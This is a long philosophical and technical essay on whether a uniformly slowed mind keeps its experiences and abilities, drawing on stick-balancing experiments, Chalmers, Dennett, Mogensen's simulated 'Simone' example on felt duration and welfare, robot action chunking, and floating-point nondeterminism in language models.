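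Everyone could balance a stick at every delay, but they needed longer sticks as the delay increased. For 21 of the 27 people, the length of the shortest stick they could balance closely followed the square of the total delay. It was always longer than the theoretical minimum, which for the average person would rise from about 1.1 to 3.5 metres. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in judging the stick's movement and in controlling the hand. The experiment supports the formula for delays of up to about 0.7 seconds, but it delayed only the feedback, and a person whose muscles and thoughts were also slow would have other problems.

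The experts studied by Milton and colleagues could balance a 0.32-metre stick for four minutes, although the formula gives a minimum of 0.39 metres for their delay. They must have been doing more than reacting to the stick's earlier angle and speed. Their brains may have used a model of the stick to predict its current position from what they saw 0.23 seconds earlier and a record of the commands sent since. With a perfect model, this would cancel the delay completely.

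Prediction would be much harder for the slowed person, because small errors grow quickly. Once a one-metre stick is falling, its tilt grows about 2.4 times in 0.23 seconds but nearly 7,000 times in 2.3 seconds. An error of a hundredth of a degree in the estimated starting tilt could grow to tens of degrees by the time the hand moved.

People may not predict when reacting is enough. Nagy and colleagues asked 31 people, six of whom had practiced for many days, to balance a 90 cm stick on a cart that slid along a track. A model that reacted to delayed information matched the movements of both practiced and unpracticed people better than one that predicted. Reacting alone can balance this stick only if the delay is below about 0.34 seconds, so someone with a delay of 0.23 seconds can manage this way. If a slowdown made that delay 50 per cent longer, the person would be past the limit and would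 have to switch strategies or fail.

Other tasks have no such limit. *Establishing metrics and control laws for the learning process* (Buza, Milton and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which people tilt a beam to bring a rolling cart to rest at its middle. If the person directly sets the beam's angle, the task is possible in theory with any delay, but the responses must weaken as the delay grows. With ten times the delay, the beam should tilt only a hundredth as far for the same displacement. A person slowed tenfold who kept their old habits would tilt it much too far, and the cart would swing more and more widely. They could do the task again, at a tenth of the speed, by learning new habits.

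### Same rules, different inputs

The example of the person balancing a stick helps clarify whether a slowed mind is functionally equivalent to the original. The slowed person drops the stick, sees it on the floor and perhaps feels annoyed, while the original is still balancing it. Their states soon have little in common, but this alone does not mean that their functional organizations differ, because the original would also have felt annoyed if someone had knocked the stick away. Likewise, two copies of the same automaton can go through different states because they receive different inputs.

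The answer therefore depends on what counts as the same input. Suppose a flash of light lasting 10 ms has a certain effect on the original person. If the slowed person's eyes also work ten times as slowly, a flash of the same brightness must last 100 ms to have that effect on them. Chalmers notes that restricting which physical inputs may correspond to which inputs of the automaton is generally useful, but he doesn't specify the restrictions. The slowed person implements the same automaton if their 100 ms flash may correspond to the same automaton input as the original's 10 ms flash, but not if an input must last the same clock time for both people.

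The two people satisfy the looser rule because they are disposed to do the same things in surroundings that match their own pace. They don't satisfy the stricter rule, which requires them to be disposed to do the same things with the same actual sticks and flashes. Both rules are consistent with Chalmers's definition of implementation, so the definition does not settle which dispositions matter.

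Chalmers's exemption for knowledge and other states that depend partly on the surroundings covers some of the difference. If a slowed tennis player takes three seconds to see that the ball is over the net, the belief is false by the time it forms. On Chalmers's view, the player's brain may be making its usual contribution, and the failure is in how it fits with the surroundings. He similarly holds that two systems with the same organization share perception, learning and other states that he defines by their causal roles, provided that each system has an appropriate relation to its environment.

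This is a bigger concession for a slowed mind than for someone who moves to a place where one of their beliefs is false. The move can leave nearly all their other beliefs true, whereas a tenfold slowdown disturbs almost everything that involves keeping up with the world, including conversation, catching, driving and crossing the road. A slowed person might keep the internal part of all these abilities but be unable to use any of them.

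### Speed as a condition of intelligence

Daniel Dennett gave these lost abilities more importance, arguing in "Fast Thinking", an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, that speed is essential to intelligence. He held that a creature is not intelligent in practice, however complicated it is inside, if it cannot work out what matters in its changing surroundings in time to look after itself. Dennett was replying to John Searle's story of the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Anyone following such rules by hand would be far too slow to hold a real conversation.

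The person with the stick fits Dennett's argument well. But the argument only requires a mind to be fast enough for its surroundings. The same slowed person would look after themselves perfectly well in an equally slow world. The argument gives a reason to deny that a slowed mind has practical intelligence in our world, but no reason to think it has stopped having experiences.

In their 1990 article "Could a Machine Think?", Paul and Patricia Churchland used slowness to make a different point against Searle. They imagine a person waving a magnet around in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, but the room stays dark because the hand moves far too slowly. A magnet waved three times a second produces waves about 100,000 kilometres long, while visible light has a frequency of several hundred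 trillion cycles per second. A critic of Maxwell would therefore be wrong to conclude from the darkness that light has nothing to do with electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands think the Chinese room misleads in the same way, because we can't judge by common sense what such a process would amount to at the right scale and speed.

This comparison is a good reason to distrust the intuition that a very slow process could not be a mind, but it is not evidence that such a process could be one. The waves from the magnet obey the same laws as light, but nobody can see by them. The comparison fits equally well whether consciousness can occur at any speed, like electromagnetism in general, or only within a certain range, like visible light. In the second case, a brain slowed far enough would leave that range.

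### Links that are too slow for consciousness

Speed also comes up in a debate over whether a mind can include things outside the head. In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers argued that it can. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries and trusts. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so they count its contents among his beliefs. They did not extend the argument to conscious experience. Chalmers later suggested that consciousness may need direct access to information at a very high bandwidth (a lot of information in a short time). Clark agreed that, in humans, only neural processes may be fast enough.

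Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, rejects several versions of this claim. If it means that only neurons can exchange information quickly enough, it is false, because computers already carry out more operations per second than brains do. If it means that the connection between neurons and other things is too slow, it conflicts with ordinary vision, in which outside information changes experience more or less in real time. If it means that outside information is not direct enough, it is hard to see why glasses should be any less direct than the eye.

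The example of vision shows that outside events can affect experience quickly, but something can affect an experience without being part of it, so the example does not quite answer Clark and Chalmers. Vold replies that they have not explained why a connection fast enough to change experience in real time would be too slow to be part of it. This puts the burden of proof on them, though it does not show that the connection is fast enough to be part of experience.

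Vold also doubts that speed matters in principle. The parts of a wristwatch move at different speeds, and the watch works as long as each part does its job at the right time. This is a claim about relative timing, so it also applies when a brain slows down and the devices connected to it do not. Suppose an electronic aid takes 200 ms to answer a signal from the brain. For a brain running at a tenth of normal speed, that delay is equivalent to 20 ms for a normal brain, and ten times as much information gets through during each step of the brain's activity. So if outside links are too slow only in comparison with neurons, slowing the brain would make it easier for consciousness to extend beyond it. If they are too slow in absolute terms, a sufficiently slow brain would not be conscious either, whatever it was connected to. Clark and Chalmers's suggestion about speed has to be read in one of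 these two ways, and the second conflicts with the idea that a uniformly slowed mind keeps its experiences.

Vold's final challenge is to explain why speed should matter for conscious states but not for unconscious beliefs such as Otto's. Clark answers that such beliefs do not have to be rebuilt from moment to moment. This distinction also applies to a slowed mind. Its belief that the museum is on 53rd Street will still be true however long it takes to recall, but its perception of a moving car will be out of date.

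### Machines that act while still computing

A robot or a computer program has the slowed mind's problem whenever its surroundings change before it has finished computing a response. Many recent robots use a neural network that produces a "chunk" of motor commands at a time. If the robot carries out 50 commands a second and the network needs 100 ms to compute a new chunk, the robot needs five commands before the new chunk is ready. It can stop and wait, which is dangerous in the middle of a throw, or it can finish its old commands and then switch. But the new chunk may follow a different plan, such as going round the other side of an obstacle, and the switch can make the arm jerk.

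In 2025 Kevin Black and colleagues introduced a method called real-time chunking to deal with this. The robot starts computing the next chunk while still carrying out the current one. The method fixes the commands that the robot will carry out before the computation finishes, and makes the rest of the new chunk continue smoothly from them. In the example, it would fix five commands. On a computer half as fast, it would fix ten, so the robot would follow a plan based on old information for longer. The same network, running the same calculations in the same order, can therefore move the robot differently on a slower computer.

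The effect of delay on a language-model agent depends on whether the test environment keeps changing while the agent reasons. A turn-based game stays still between moves, so an agent that reasons for a minute can do as well as one that needs a second. In a game or market that keeps moving, a better answer can arrive too late to be of use. If a game advances once a second and the agent reasons for 20 seconds, its move responds to a position that is 20 steps old. A smaller model that answers in one second may beat it, even if the larger model would win every turn-based game. One possible design is to run a quick process that always has a move ready alongside a slower one that plans ahead. This keeps the agent in time with the game but requires organizing it differently.

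Speech models that listen while they talk have the tightest schedule. An older voice assistant waits for the speaker to finish and then prepares a reply. At every step, a "full-duplex" model takes in a short slice of sound and produces one of its own, which may be silence, so people can interrupt it. Suppose each slice lasts 80 ms. If the computer needs 60 ms to process one, the model keeps up. If it needs 160 ms, the model has processed only the first 30 seconds after a minute of conversation. If the person then says "stop", the model will keep talking, although its rule for responding to the word has not changed.

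### Three ways to restore the match

The most direct way for a slowed mind to recover its old relation to its surroundings is to slow the surroundings as well. If the mind and everything it senses and acts on run ten times slower, its inputs arrive at the same points in its activity as before, and its actions take effect in time. Nobody can do this for falling objects, since gravity would have to be a hundred times weaker. But some surroundings already wait for a response, such as a turn-based game, a friend who exchanges letters, or a program that pauses for an answer. With these, a slowed mind can do nearly everything it used to do, although its replies will take noticeably longer.

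A simulated world that runs at the slowed mind's own pace can restore all the original relative timing, including that of motion under gravity. The mind and the simulation form a closed system that can go through the same states as the original mind in an equivalent world. The mind can balance a simulated stick one metre long but not a real one, so the disposition it has kept is toward objects in the simulation. If it has no link to the outside, it also learns nothing about how the actual world is changing.

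A buffer that records inputs and plays them back at a tenth of the speed lets the mind follow actual events. This works well for a film or a lecture, because the mind receives the same inputs at the same points in its activity as an unslowed viewer would. But the mind falls steadily behind. After an hour, it has experienced six minutes of the recording and has 54 minutes left. The buffer must eventually leave things out or run out of space.

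A buffer also cannot respond to what the mind does. If a viewer turns their head, the recording still shows whatever the camera was pointing at. By the time the mind moves its hand to save a falling stick, the stick has long since hit the floor. For balancing, a buffer is worse than no remedy, because the delay starts at 2.3 seconds and keeps growing.

| Remedy | Are the mind's states the same as before? | What can it still do? |
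|---|---|---|
| Slow the surroundings | yes, if everything it interacts with slows equally | act on actual things, but only at their slower pace |
| Simulate a world | yes, if the simulation is accurate enough | act on simulated things at its own pace |
| Buffer the inputs | only if its actions would not have changed the inputs | follow actual events late, without affecting them |

None of these remedies restores the ability to balance an ordinary stick in ordinary gravity. The slowed person would need a fast device to move their hand, much as the factory owner needed a governor to work the steam valve. The person could decide to balance the stick, and the device would make the corrections. On Clark and Chalmers's view of Otto's notebook, the device might count as part of the person's mind. But it would be a new part that ran at the world's pace, so adding it would change the person's organization.

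## The experienced present in a simulated life run at several speeds

If a simulated world runs at the same pace as the slowed mind living in it, the mind can keep up with events. Matching the pace does not settle what the mind experiences, or how much its pleasures and pains should count. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses both questions using the example of Simone, a woman whose whole life is simulated at several speeds.

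### Simone and her copies

When Simone is born, tiny probes spread through her nervous system and record all its activity, down to the molecular level, until she dies. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate everything her nervous system did. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, and that the recordings are detailed enough. On these assumptions, each run of the simulation creates a new person with the same experiences as Simone. The engineers can adjust the speed of the hardware so that one run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, although the computer performs exactly the same computations each time.

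The program has to calculate each state from the one before. If it only played the recordings back, it would be no more a mind than Chalmers's videotape of a person's life.

Suppose Simone lived for 80 years. A simulation of her whole life that takes an hour runs about 700,000 times as fast as she lived, so one second of her life takes about 1.4 microseconds. The engineers could also run the simulation at a tenth of her speed, which would take 800 years. If they start these two runs and one at normal speed together, then after an hour the fast copy has died of old age, the normal copy is an hour old and the slow copy is six minutes old.

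Many people think that speed makes no difference to how good or bad these lives are, as far as that depends on how the experiences feel. The copies cannot tell their lives apart, so in this respect the lives seem equally good. Since the clock time of each pleasure and pain varies enormously between runs, how long an experience feels seems to be what counts. Mogensen finds this explanation plausible if the lives are equally good, but he doubts that they are.

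The example raises three separate questions:

1. Does each run produce the same kind of mind as Simone's?
2. Does that mind have the same experiences?
3. Do those experiences contain the same amount of good and bad?

Answering "yes" to one of these questions does not imply "yes" to the next. Two people can both have minds but see different colors, and two headaches can feel alike at every moment although one is worse because it lasts longer. Chalmers left the second question open when he allowed that a change of speed might invert colors. That question is harder for experiences of time, because an experience of a one-second sound might have to last a second.

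### Three models of the experienced present

When people listen to a melody, they seem to hear each note give way to the next, rather than hear single notes and then infer their order. William James therefore argued in 1890 that the present people experience, the specious present, is a brief stretch of time rather than an instant.

Estimates of the length of the experienced present vary. *The Specious Present*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on temporal consciousness, lists estimates including 0.3 seconds, 0.75 seconds, and 2 to 3 seconds, while James's own was about 12 seconds. It suggests testing the longer estimates by clapping three times, a second apart, and checking whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when you hear the third.

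*Temporal Consciousness* (2010), the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three models of how people come to have such experiences. Suppose Simone hears two half-second notes, do and then re, and her specious present is just long enough to include both.

On the cinematic model, her experience is a rapid series of snapshots, like the frames of a film. No snapshot contains any change, and she combines her present snapshot with a very recent memory. In the slow copy, snapshots succeed one another and memories fade at a tenth of the usual rate, so the copy has the same memory of *do* as she does when *re* begins. Each of the copy's snapshots lasts longer, but this doesn't change what it presents, because a snapshot presents only an instant.

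On the retentional model, an experience is instantaneous or very brief, but it presents a longer interval. When re ends, Simone is in a single state that presents do followed by re. The slow copy reaches the same state ten seconds after do began, instead of one. The model doesn't require a state to last as long as the events it presents, so the slow copy's state can still present one second of music.

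Integrated information theory leaves open whether a thousandfold slowdown would stretch the subject's present from 210 ms to three and a half minutes. A retentionalist can answer that the slowed brain still experiences a present of about a fifth of a second, because it is in the same state as the brain at normal speed.

On the extensional model, an experience lasts as long as the events it presents. Simone hears *do* during the first half of her one-second experience and *re* during the second half. The slow copy's experience of the notes takes ten seconds, so on this model it presents ten seconds of music. This is inaccurate by a clock inside the simulation, which measures the music at one second. It is accurate by the laboratory clock, because the processes that stand for the music took ten seconds. Either way, the experience presents notes ten times as long as the ones Simone heard, so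 the copy does not have her experience.

The copy would disagree. She goes through the same brain states as Simone, so she will say that each note lasted half a second. An extensionalist who insists on absolute durations must therefore hold that she is wrong about nearly every duration she has experienced, much as Chalmers's Joe was wrong about nearly every color.

### Matching order but not seconds

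Extensionalists need not claim that experiences match events in absolute duration. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) defends the principle that an experience's temporal structure matches the apparent temporal structure of the events it presents. He accepts that if somebody experiences an event as lasting two seconds, the experience must last two seconds. But he thinks people never experience durations in such absolute terms, so he defends matching only for succession, order, simultaneity and relative duration.

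A uniform slowdown preserves all of these. The slow copy hears *do* before *re*, and hears each for equally long, just as Simone did. So Phillips can agree that the copy and Simone have the same experience.

A common pace that varies causes more trouble. Suppose the computer runs at normal speed during *do*, then slows to a tenth of that during *re* because other programs are using the processor. Hearing *do* takes half a second and hearing *re* takes five. If relative durations in experience must match those in the computer, the copy should experience *re* as ten times as long as *do*. But she goes through the same states as Simone did, so she will say that the notes were equally long and could tap evenly along with them.

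Phillips supports his view by asking readers to listen to somebody knock twice at a door and consider whether their experience of the first knock lasted longer than their experience of the second. He predicts they will know the answer easily. The copy could answer the same question about the notes do and re just as easily, but she would be wrong by the laboratory clock. This could happen in practice, because the steps of a digital simulation often take different amounts of clock time.

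In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme (2022) gives a different reason to think that relative durations are not enough. If listeners experienced only the durations of a song's sounds relative to each other, they would notice no difference between an hour-long song and a version compressed into 15 minutes, but they do. She concludes that people experience the sounds relative to something that stays constant when the song is compressed.

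That constant could be the pace of the listener's own mental processes. If the engineers slowed only the music in the simulation, the copy would hear that it was slow. If they slow everything, her mental processes slow along with the song, and it seems to her to have its usual length. Merino-Rajme's argument therefore counts against a view on which the sounds are compared only with one another, but not against one on which they are compared with the pace of the listener's mental processes.

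### Whether a simulated clock helps

Mogensen describes a simulation of Simone's nervous system, but the engineers could add a simulated room with a clock on the wall. By this clock, *do* and *re* together last a second on every run, and so does the experience of hearing them, even if the computer slows down halfway through. An extensionalist who measures both the music and the experience by the simulated clock can therefore say that they always match.

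However, the simulated clock's reading is a number that the program increases as it completes steps, not a measure of duration in the ordinary sense. If somebody paused the computer for a year between the notes do and re, the clock would show no gap. Saying that an experience lasts one simulated second means only that the computer completed a certain number of steps while producing it.

Extensionalists usually mean more than this when they say that experience takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the commonsense view behind their model with a two-hour film, which produces two hours of experience over the same stretch of ordinary time. If extensionalists count steps instead, they still disagree with retentionalists about whether hearing *do* and then *re* are successive parts of one experience. But they can no longer say that a person experiences a second of music by having an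 experience that lasts a second.

Appealing to relativity, in which there is no single correct clock, would not show that the simulated clock is the right one. Mogensen measures the objective duration of a pain in proper time. For a simulated person, a clock beside the computer would measure proper time, and it would agree with the clock on the laboratory wall.

### Brief experiences that still take time

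In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) defends a form of retentionalism on which an experience takes some time but has no shorter experiences as parts. He calls such experiences atoms. On his view, when Simone hears *do* followed by *re*, the physical process behind her experience takes time, but her experience does not contain an experience of *do* followed by an experience of *re*.

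Lee's main argument is about how brains get information about time. The signals for *do* arrive before the signals for *re*. To register that one followed the other, the brain has to keep a trace of *do*, combine it with *re*, and produce a state that represents both at once. Lee thinks the experience depends on this final state. In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, he argues that the facts about how brains represent time are incompatible with the intuitive idea that experiences mirror the structure of events.

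If the process behind an atom normally takes 50 ms, it takes half a second in the slow copy and 50 seconds in a copy a thousand times slower than Simone. Lee suggests that there are no shorter experiences because the stages of the process may be too brief to produce any. If he means brief in absolute time, the slowdown might matter. A stage that used to last 1 ms would last a second in the thousandfold slowdown, which might be long enough to produce its own experience, and the atom could then break up into parts. If he means that a single stage contains too little of the process, slowing it down makes no difference. The second reading fits his main argument better, because an early stage has not yet combined do with re, however long it lasts.

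Lee also needs to explain why the slow copy's state presents one second of music when the signals that produced the state took ten. He suggests, without fully defending the idea, that people may experience the durations of events in relation to processes in their brains, much as they may see the sizes of objects in relation to their bodies. A uniform slowdown preserves the relations between those durations and the brain processes.

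Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, doubts that the three models really disagree. Suppose a light changes from red to green and somebody reports the change. On every model, information about the red light must stay in the brain until the brain detects green, and the two must then combine to produce the report. The models differ only over which parts of this process are conscious experiences and which are memories, and we cannot tell by introspection which model is right.

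Prosser suggests that there may be no exact moment when information becomes conscious, just as there may be no exact moment when a large organization such as the BBC receives information that reaches its parts at different times. We could say only that over some period a person becomes aware of A, then B, then C, and there may be nothing more to what this is like than those events and their order. Simone and her slow copy become aware of the same events in the same order. If Prosser is right, their lives are alike in this respect, and it is a mistake to ask whether the slow copy's experience of do and re really lasted ten seconds.

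This argument relies on the principle that we should be suspicious of any difference in experience that introspection could never detect. Someone who believes that a change of speed could alter experience without being noticed will reject that principle. The principle gives no reason to doubt the difference in speed itself, which anyone in the laboratory can measure with a watch.

In *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint*, Viera (2019) argues that neither atoms nor mirroring can be the basis of a general theory, because there is more than one kind of temporal experience. If so, the slow copy might share only some of Simone's temporal experiences. For instance, the copy might have all those that depend on atoms but none that must last as long as what they present.

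### How long an experience feels

Felt duration is how long an experience seems to last while it is going on, whereas judged duration is how long somebody believes it lasted. Mogensen points out that if a person in pain for six minutes believed it had lasted only five, the mistake would not make the pain any less bad. Psychologists have found some evidence for the distinction. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly do not match their estimates of how long the sounds lasted.

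Lee compares two imaginary people called Quickly and Slowly. What a one-second sound is like for Slowly is what a two-second sound is like for Quickly. A tempting explanation is that Slowly packs more information into each second of experience, and that felt duration just is the amount of information in an experience. Lee has several objections:

- Hearing distinguishes much shorter intervals than sight does, but time does not seem to pass more slowly in hearing.
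- People who close their eyes take in far less information, but time does not suddenly speed up for them.
- A creature could have experiences full of information but no mechanism for keeping track of time. It would have no sense of how long anything lasted.
- Another creature could keep time with circuits that made no use of the flow of information. It would have a sense of duration anyway.

Lee concludes that the flow of information may help some brains keep time, but that felt duration does not consist in it. He thinks that an extended experience has no felt duration of its own and only seems, in retrospect, to have lasted a certain time.

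Phillips (2012), in *Attention to the Passage of Time*, proposes that people measure the duration of an event by how much else goes on in their minds during it, including thoughts, mental images and memories. He uses this to explain a 1976 experiment in which people dealt cards for 42 seconds and then estimated how long they had spent. Those who dealt the cards into a single pile estimated 53 seconds on average, those who sorted them by color 43, and those who sorted them by suit 31. Phillips suggests that sorting by suit takes more unconscious processing and so allows fewer conscious thoughts.

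Valtteri Arstila has used a similar idea to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. Phillips cites a survey of people who had believed they were about to die. Of these, 78 per cent said time had passed differently, nearly always more slowly, and 68 per cent said their thoughts had sped up.

*A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (Merino-Rajme, 2014) proposes that experience comes in separate units called quanta, each of which feels one unit of time long. How long an event feels depends on the number of quanta it takes to experience it or, if the event is very short, on the fraction of a quantum it seems to fill.

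There is some evidence that perception works in separate units. Mogensen describes a 2020 study in which people watched a stream of vertical lines. Two small shifts in opposite directions canceled each other out if they came within 450 ms. When shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two canceled, although the second and third were much closer together. This suggests that the brain finishes one stretch of about 450 ms before it begins another.

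All these proposals imply that a uniform slowdown leaves felt duration unchanged. When the slow copy listens to a song, she has as many thoughts, quanta and pieces of information to process as Simone did, and the song seems just as long to her afterward. It lasts ten times as long by the laboratory clock, but these theories don't connect that clock with how long the song feels. A theory would give a different result only if it measured something per second of laboratory time, such as the rate at which information arrives.

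The result changes if the surroundings stay at normal speed. If the engineers connect the slow copy to a camera in the laboratory, she has time for only a tenth as many thoughts as a normal observer while somebody crosses the room. On Phillips's account, the crossing therefore seems very brief to her. He accepts that slower thoughts and faster surroundings are indistinguishable from the inside.

### How much a headache counts

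Suppose Simone once had a headache for an hour. All her copies have the same headache, and on any of these theories it feels an hour long to each of them.

| Run | Time for the whole life | Time for the headache | Badness if felt duration counts | Badness if clock time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 hour | 5 ms | 1 | about 1/700,000 |
| Normal | 80 years | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 800 years | 10 hours | 1 | 10 |

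If the engineers repeated the fast run continuously for 80 years, they would produce about 700,000 lives. Together, these lives would contain 700,000 times as much pain as Simone's if felt duration counts, but only as much as hers if clock time counts. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could one day have most of the world's welfare, partly because they could fit so much experience into so little time.

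Lee gives an example that makes felt duration seem important. A person must choose between two one-hour sessions of equally intense pain, knowing that their brain will run twice as fast in one of them. The commonsense choice is the session at normal speed, because the other will feel like two hours. Lee thinks this preference may be mistaken, because it depends on the pain having a felt duration of its own.

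Mogensen asks what felt duration consists in, and whether anyone would care about that for its own sake. If felt duration depends on how much a person thinks during an event, then a pain that feels longer is accompanied by faster thoughts. Faster thoughts might make a pain worse, for example by giving the person more time to dread it, but their speed alone does not seem to matter.

If felt duration is instead a number of quanta, Mogensen can think of two reasons why more quanta might make a pain worse. First, shorter quanta could reveal brief peaks of intensity that longer ones would average out, and some philosophers think intense pain is disproportionately bad, though this would not apply to a steady pain. Second, pain might come in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, so packing the bursts more closely would fill more of the hour with pain.

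The second reason limits how much worse the pain can become. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing all the gaps multiplies the time spent in pain by 1 + y/x. With bursts of 30 ms and gaps of 10 ms, the pain could become at most a third worse. For a pain to become a million times worse, the bursts would have to fill only about a millionth of normal waking life. As Mogensen points out, this explanation also makes clock time the real measure, because the pain is worse only if it fills more of the hour.

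Jason Schukraft has defended felt duration by comparing it with intensity. An electric shock matters because of how painful it feels, not how strong the current is, so perhaps a pain's duration also matters because of how long it feels. Mogensen replies in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, his summary of the paper for a general audience, that this compares the wrong things. If somebody touches a hot stove, the strength of the current corresponds to how long the hand stays on the stove, and the painfulness of the shock corresponds to how long the burning sensation lasts, which a clock can measure.

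### What happens between ticks

The table rests on the assumption that a slow run contains more clock time of pain, but this may depend on how the engineers slow the computer down. A commenter on Mogensen's summary points out that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the gaps between bursts of signals and does not slow the signals themselves.

Suppose the signals in a processor take 0.2 nanoseconds to settle after each clock tick. At normal speed the clock ticks every 0.25 nanoseconds, so signals are moving 80 per cent of the time. At a tenth of that speed it ticks every 2.5 nanoseconds, and signals are moving 8 per cent of the time. Over the whole simulation, signals move for the same total time at both speeds. If the copy feels pain only while signals are moving, her headache contains the same amount of pain on both runs, even when measured by the laboratory clock.

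But the processor also keeps its stored values between ticks, as a liquid crystal display keeps a picture until the next one replaces it. Mogensen mentions such displays as a model of how experience might be continuous while its content changes in jumps. If the copy's pain continues while the values stay in storage, the slow headache lasts ten times as long. Mogensen acknowledges that someone who thinks experience comes in bursts might deny that the runs contain different amounts of experience. So the view that clock time counts does not by itself determine how bad the slow copy's headache is.

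### Pairing the moments of two lives

One argument for treating Simone's copies alike is that their experiences are subjectively indistinguishable. Mogensen asks what this means for experiences that take time. After six minutes of pain, someone might be unable to tell whether they had felt all six or only one, with false memories of the other five. Yet six minutes of pain are clearly worse than one. He therefore counts two experiences as indistinguishable only if the subject could not tell them apart at any point, going by how things feel at that point.

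To apply this test, we need a way of pairing the moments of one life with the moments of the other. Mogensen considers the following options:

- **Clock time since the start.** After an hour, this pairs the fast copy's death with the first hour of the normal copy's life, so the two are easy to tell apart.
- **Subjective time since the start.** The lives are then indistinguishable, but this pairing assumes that subjective time is the right measure, which the argument is meant to prove.
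- **Any pairing that works.** Two experiences are indistinguishable if there is at least one way of pairing their moments so that the subject cannot tell the members of any pair apart.

The last option makes no assumption about which kind of time matters, but Mogensen has a counterexample. He imagines a mind that remembers only the last few milliseconds and feels a constant pain for exactly one second before it ceases to exist. In a second case, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, so the moment at 0.3 seconds goes with the moment at 0.6. The two moments in each pair feel the same. The two pains are therefore indistinguishable, but the longer one is surely worse, so indistinguishable experiences need not be equally bad.

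Lee had used a similar pair, a five-minute pain and a 15-minute one, to reach a very different conclusion. He thinks clock time is not part of what an experience is like. If each moment of one pain feels the same as the corresponding moment of the other, he accepts that there is no intrinsic difference between them as experiences. He concludes that we may have to rethink the idea of an amount of pain. Mogensen is more confident in the judgment that the longer pain is worse than in any theory about indistinguishable experiences, and most people would probably agree with him.

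The example counts less against the claim about Simone, because her copies differ from the mind in constant pain. Suppose that mind depends on circuits that update 1,000 times a second. A two-second pain then involves 2,000 updates and a one-second pain only 1,000, so their updates can't be paired one to one. Simone's copies all go through the same number of updates. Someone who requires updates to match could therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse and still hold that the speed of a run makes no difference.

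Mogensen could reply that a mind might change continuously, without separate updates. He argues that counting experiences is a hopeless way to measure pain in such a mind, because the number might be undefined or infinite. If every unbroken period of consciousness counted as a single experience, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. This is a good reason not to use counting as the general measure of pain, but it does not prove that running a digital simulation more slowly makes a headache worse.

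### Two brains at different speeds

A second argument for treating the copies alike is that the computer performs the same computation on every run. If the mind is a Turing machine's computation, how long a run takes should be irrelevant, because the Turing machine model doesn't include durations. Mogensen thinks their absence from the model doesn't show that they are irrelevant to the mind. Since conscious experience unfolds in time, he thinks we should presume that a model without time is incomplete.

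The argument also works without Turing machines. If two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but one takes half as long, then that brain's signals travel twice as fast and the intervals between its neurons' spikes are half as long. It seems that any plausible theory of consciousness and value, computational or not, should imply that both brains experience the same amount of pleasure and pain.

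Mogensen answers that his objection applies to any description that leaves out time. Someone who described mental processes as a series of brain states instead of computational states would make the same mistake if they inferred that speed is irrelevant because the description contains no durations. He argues only that the absence of time from a model is a bad reason to think the two brains contain the same amount of pain, and does not try to prove that the amounts differ.

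That is a fair criticism of some versions of the argument, but in the example of the two brains we can specify how long every event takes. In the earlier equations, one brain obeys dx/dt = f(x) and the other obeys dy/dt = 2f(y). Both include time, and we still have to decide whether the factor of two affects how bad a headache is.

Mogensen can point to the constant pain in favor of clock time, since it seems worse if it lasts longer. But in any ordinary brain, a longer pain also involves more neural activity, so the example does not show whether the extra time or the extra activity makes it worse. The two brains separate time from activity because they go through the same activity in different amounts of time, but people disagree about that case.

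One can therefore consistently believe that every run of Simone's life produces a mind like hers with the same experiences, and that the slow copy's headache is still ten times as bad. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance does not rule this out, because it concerns whether experiences are the same in quality, and two pains of the same quality can differ in amount.

Mogensen concludes that we should give significantly less weight to fast digital minds than felt duration would suggest, though he is unsure of this. Schukraft had put the probability that the rate of subjective experience varies between animals in a morally relevant way at 70 per cent. Mogensen puts it at 10 to 30 per cent and says that his view is not very stable.

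Even a low probability that felt duration is the right measure can give fast lives a great deal of weight. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that felt duration is the right measure and an 80 per cent chance that clock time is. The fast copy's life in the computer counts as 80 years on the first measure and an hour on the second. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is about 16 years.

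## Rounding order and batching in language models

Mogensen's example of Simone assumes that the computer performs exactly the same computations whether it simulates her life in an hour or in 800 years. This assumption is often false on a computer that many people share. The best-studied case is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. An LLM can answer the same question differently depending on how busy its server is.

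A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, giving higher scores to more likely tokens. Chatbots usually pick among the likely tokens at random, but engineers can make a model always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Even with greedy decoding, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, although its scores are supposed to depend only on the prompt and the text written so far.

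### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, illustrates this with two very unequal numbers:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0.1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) = 0.

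In the second sum, the exact value of the bracket has 21 digits, and the usual format keeps only about 16. The computer rounds the bracket to −10²⁰, and the 0.1 disappears.

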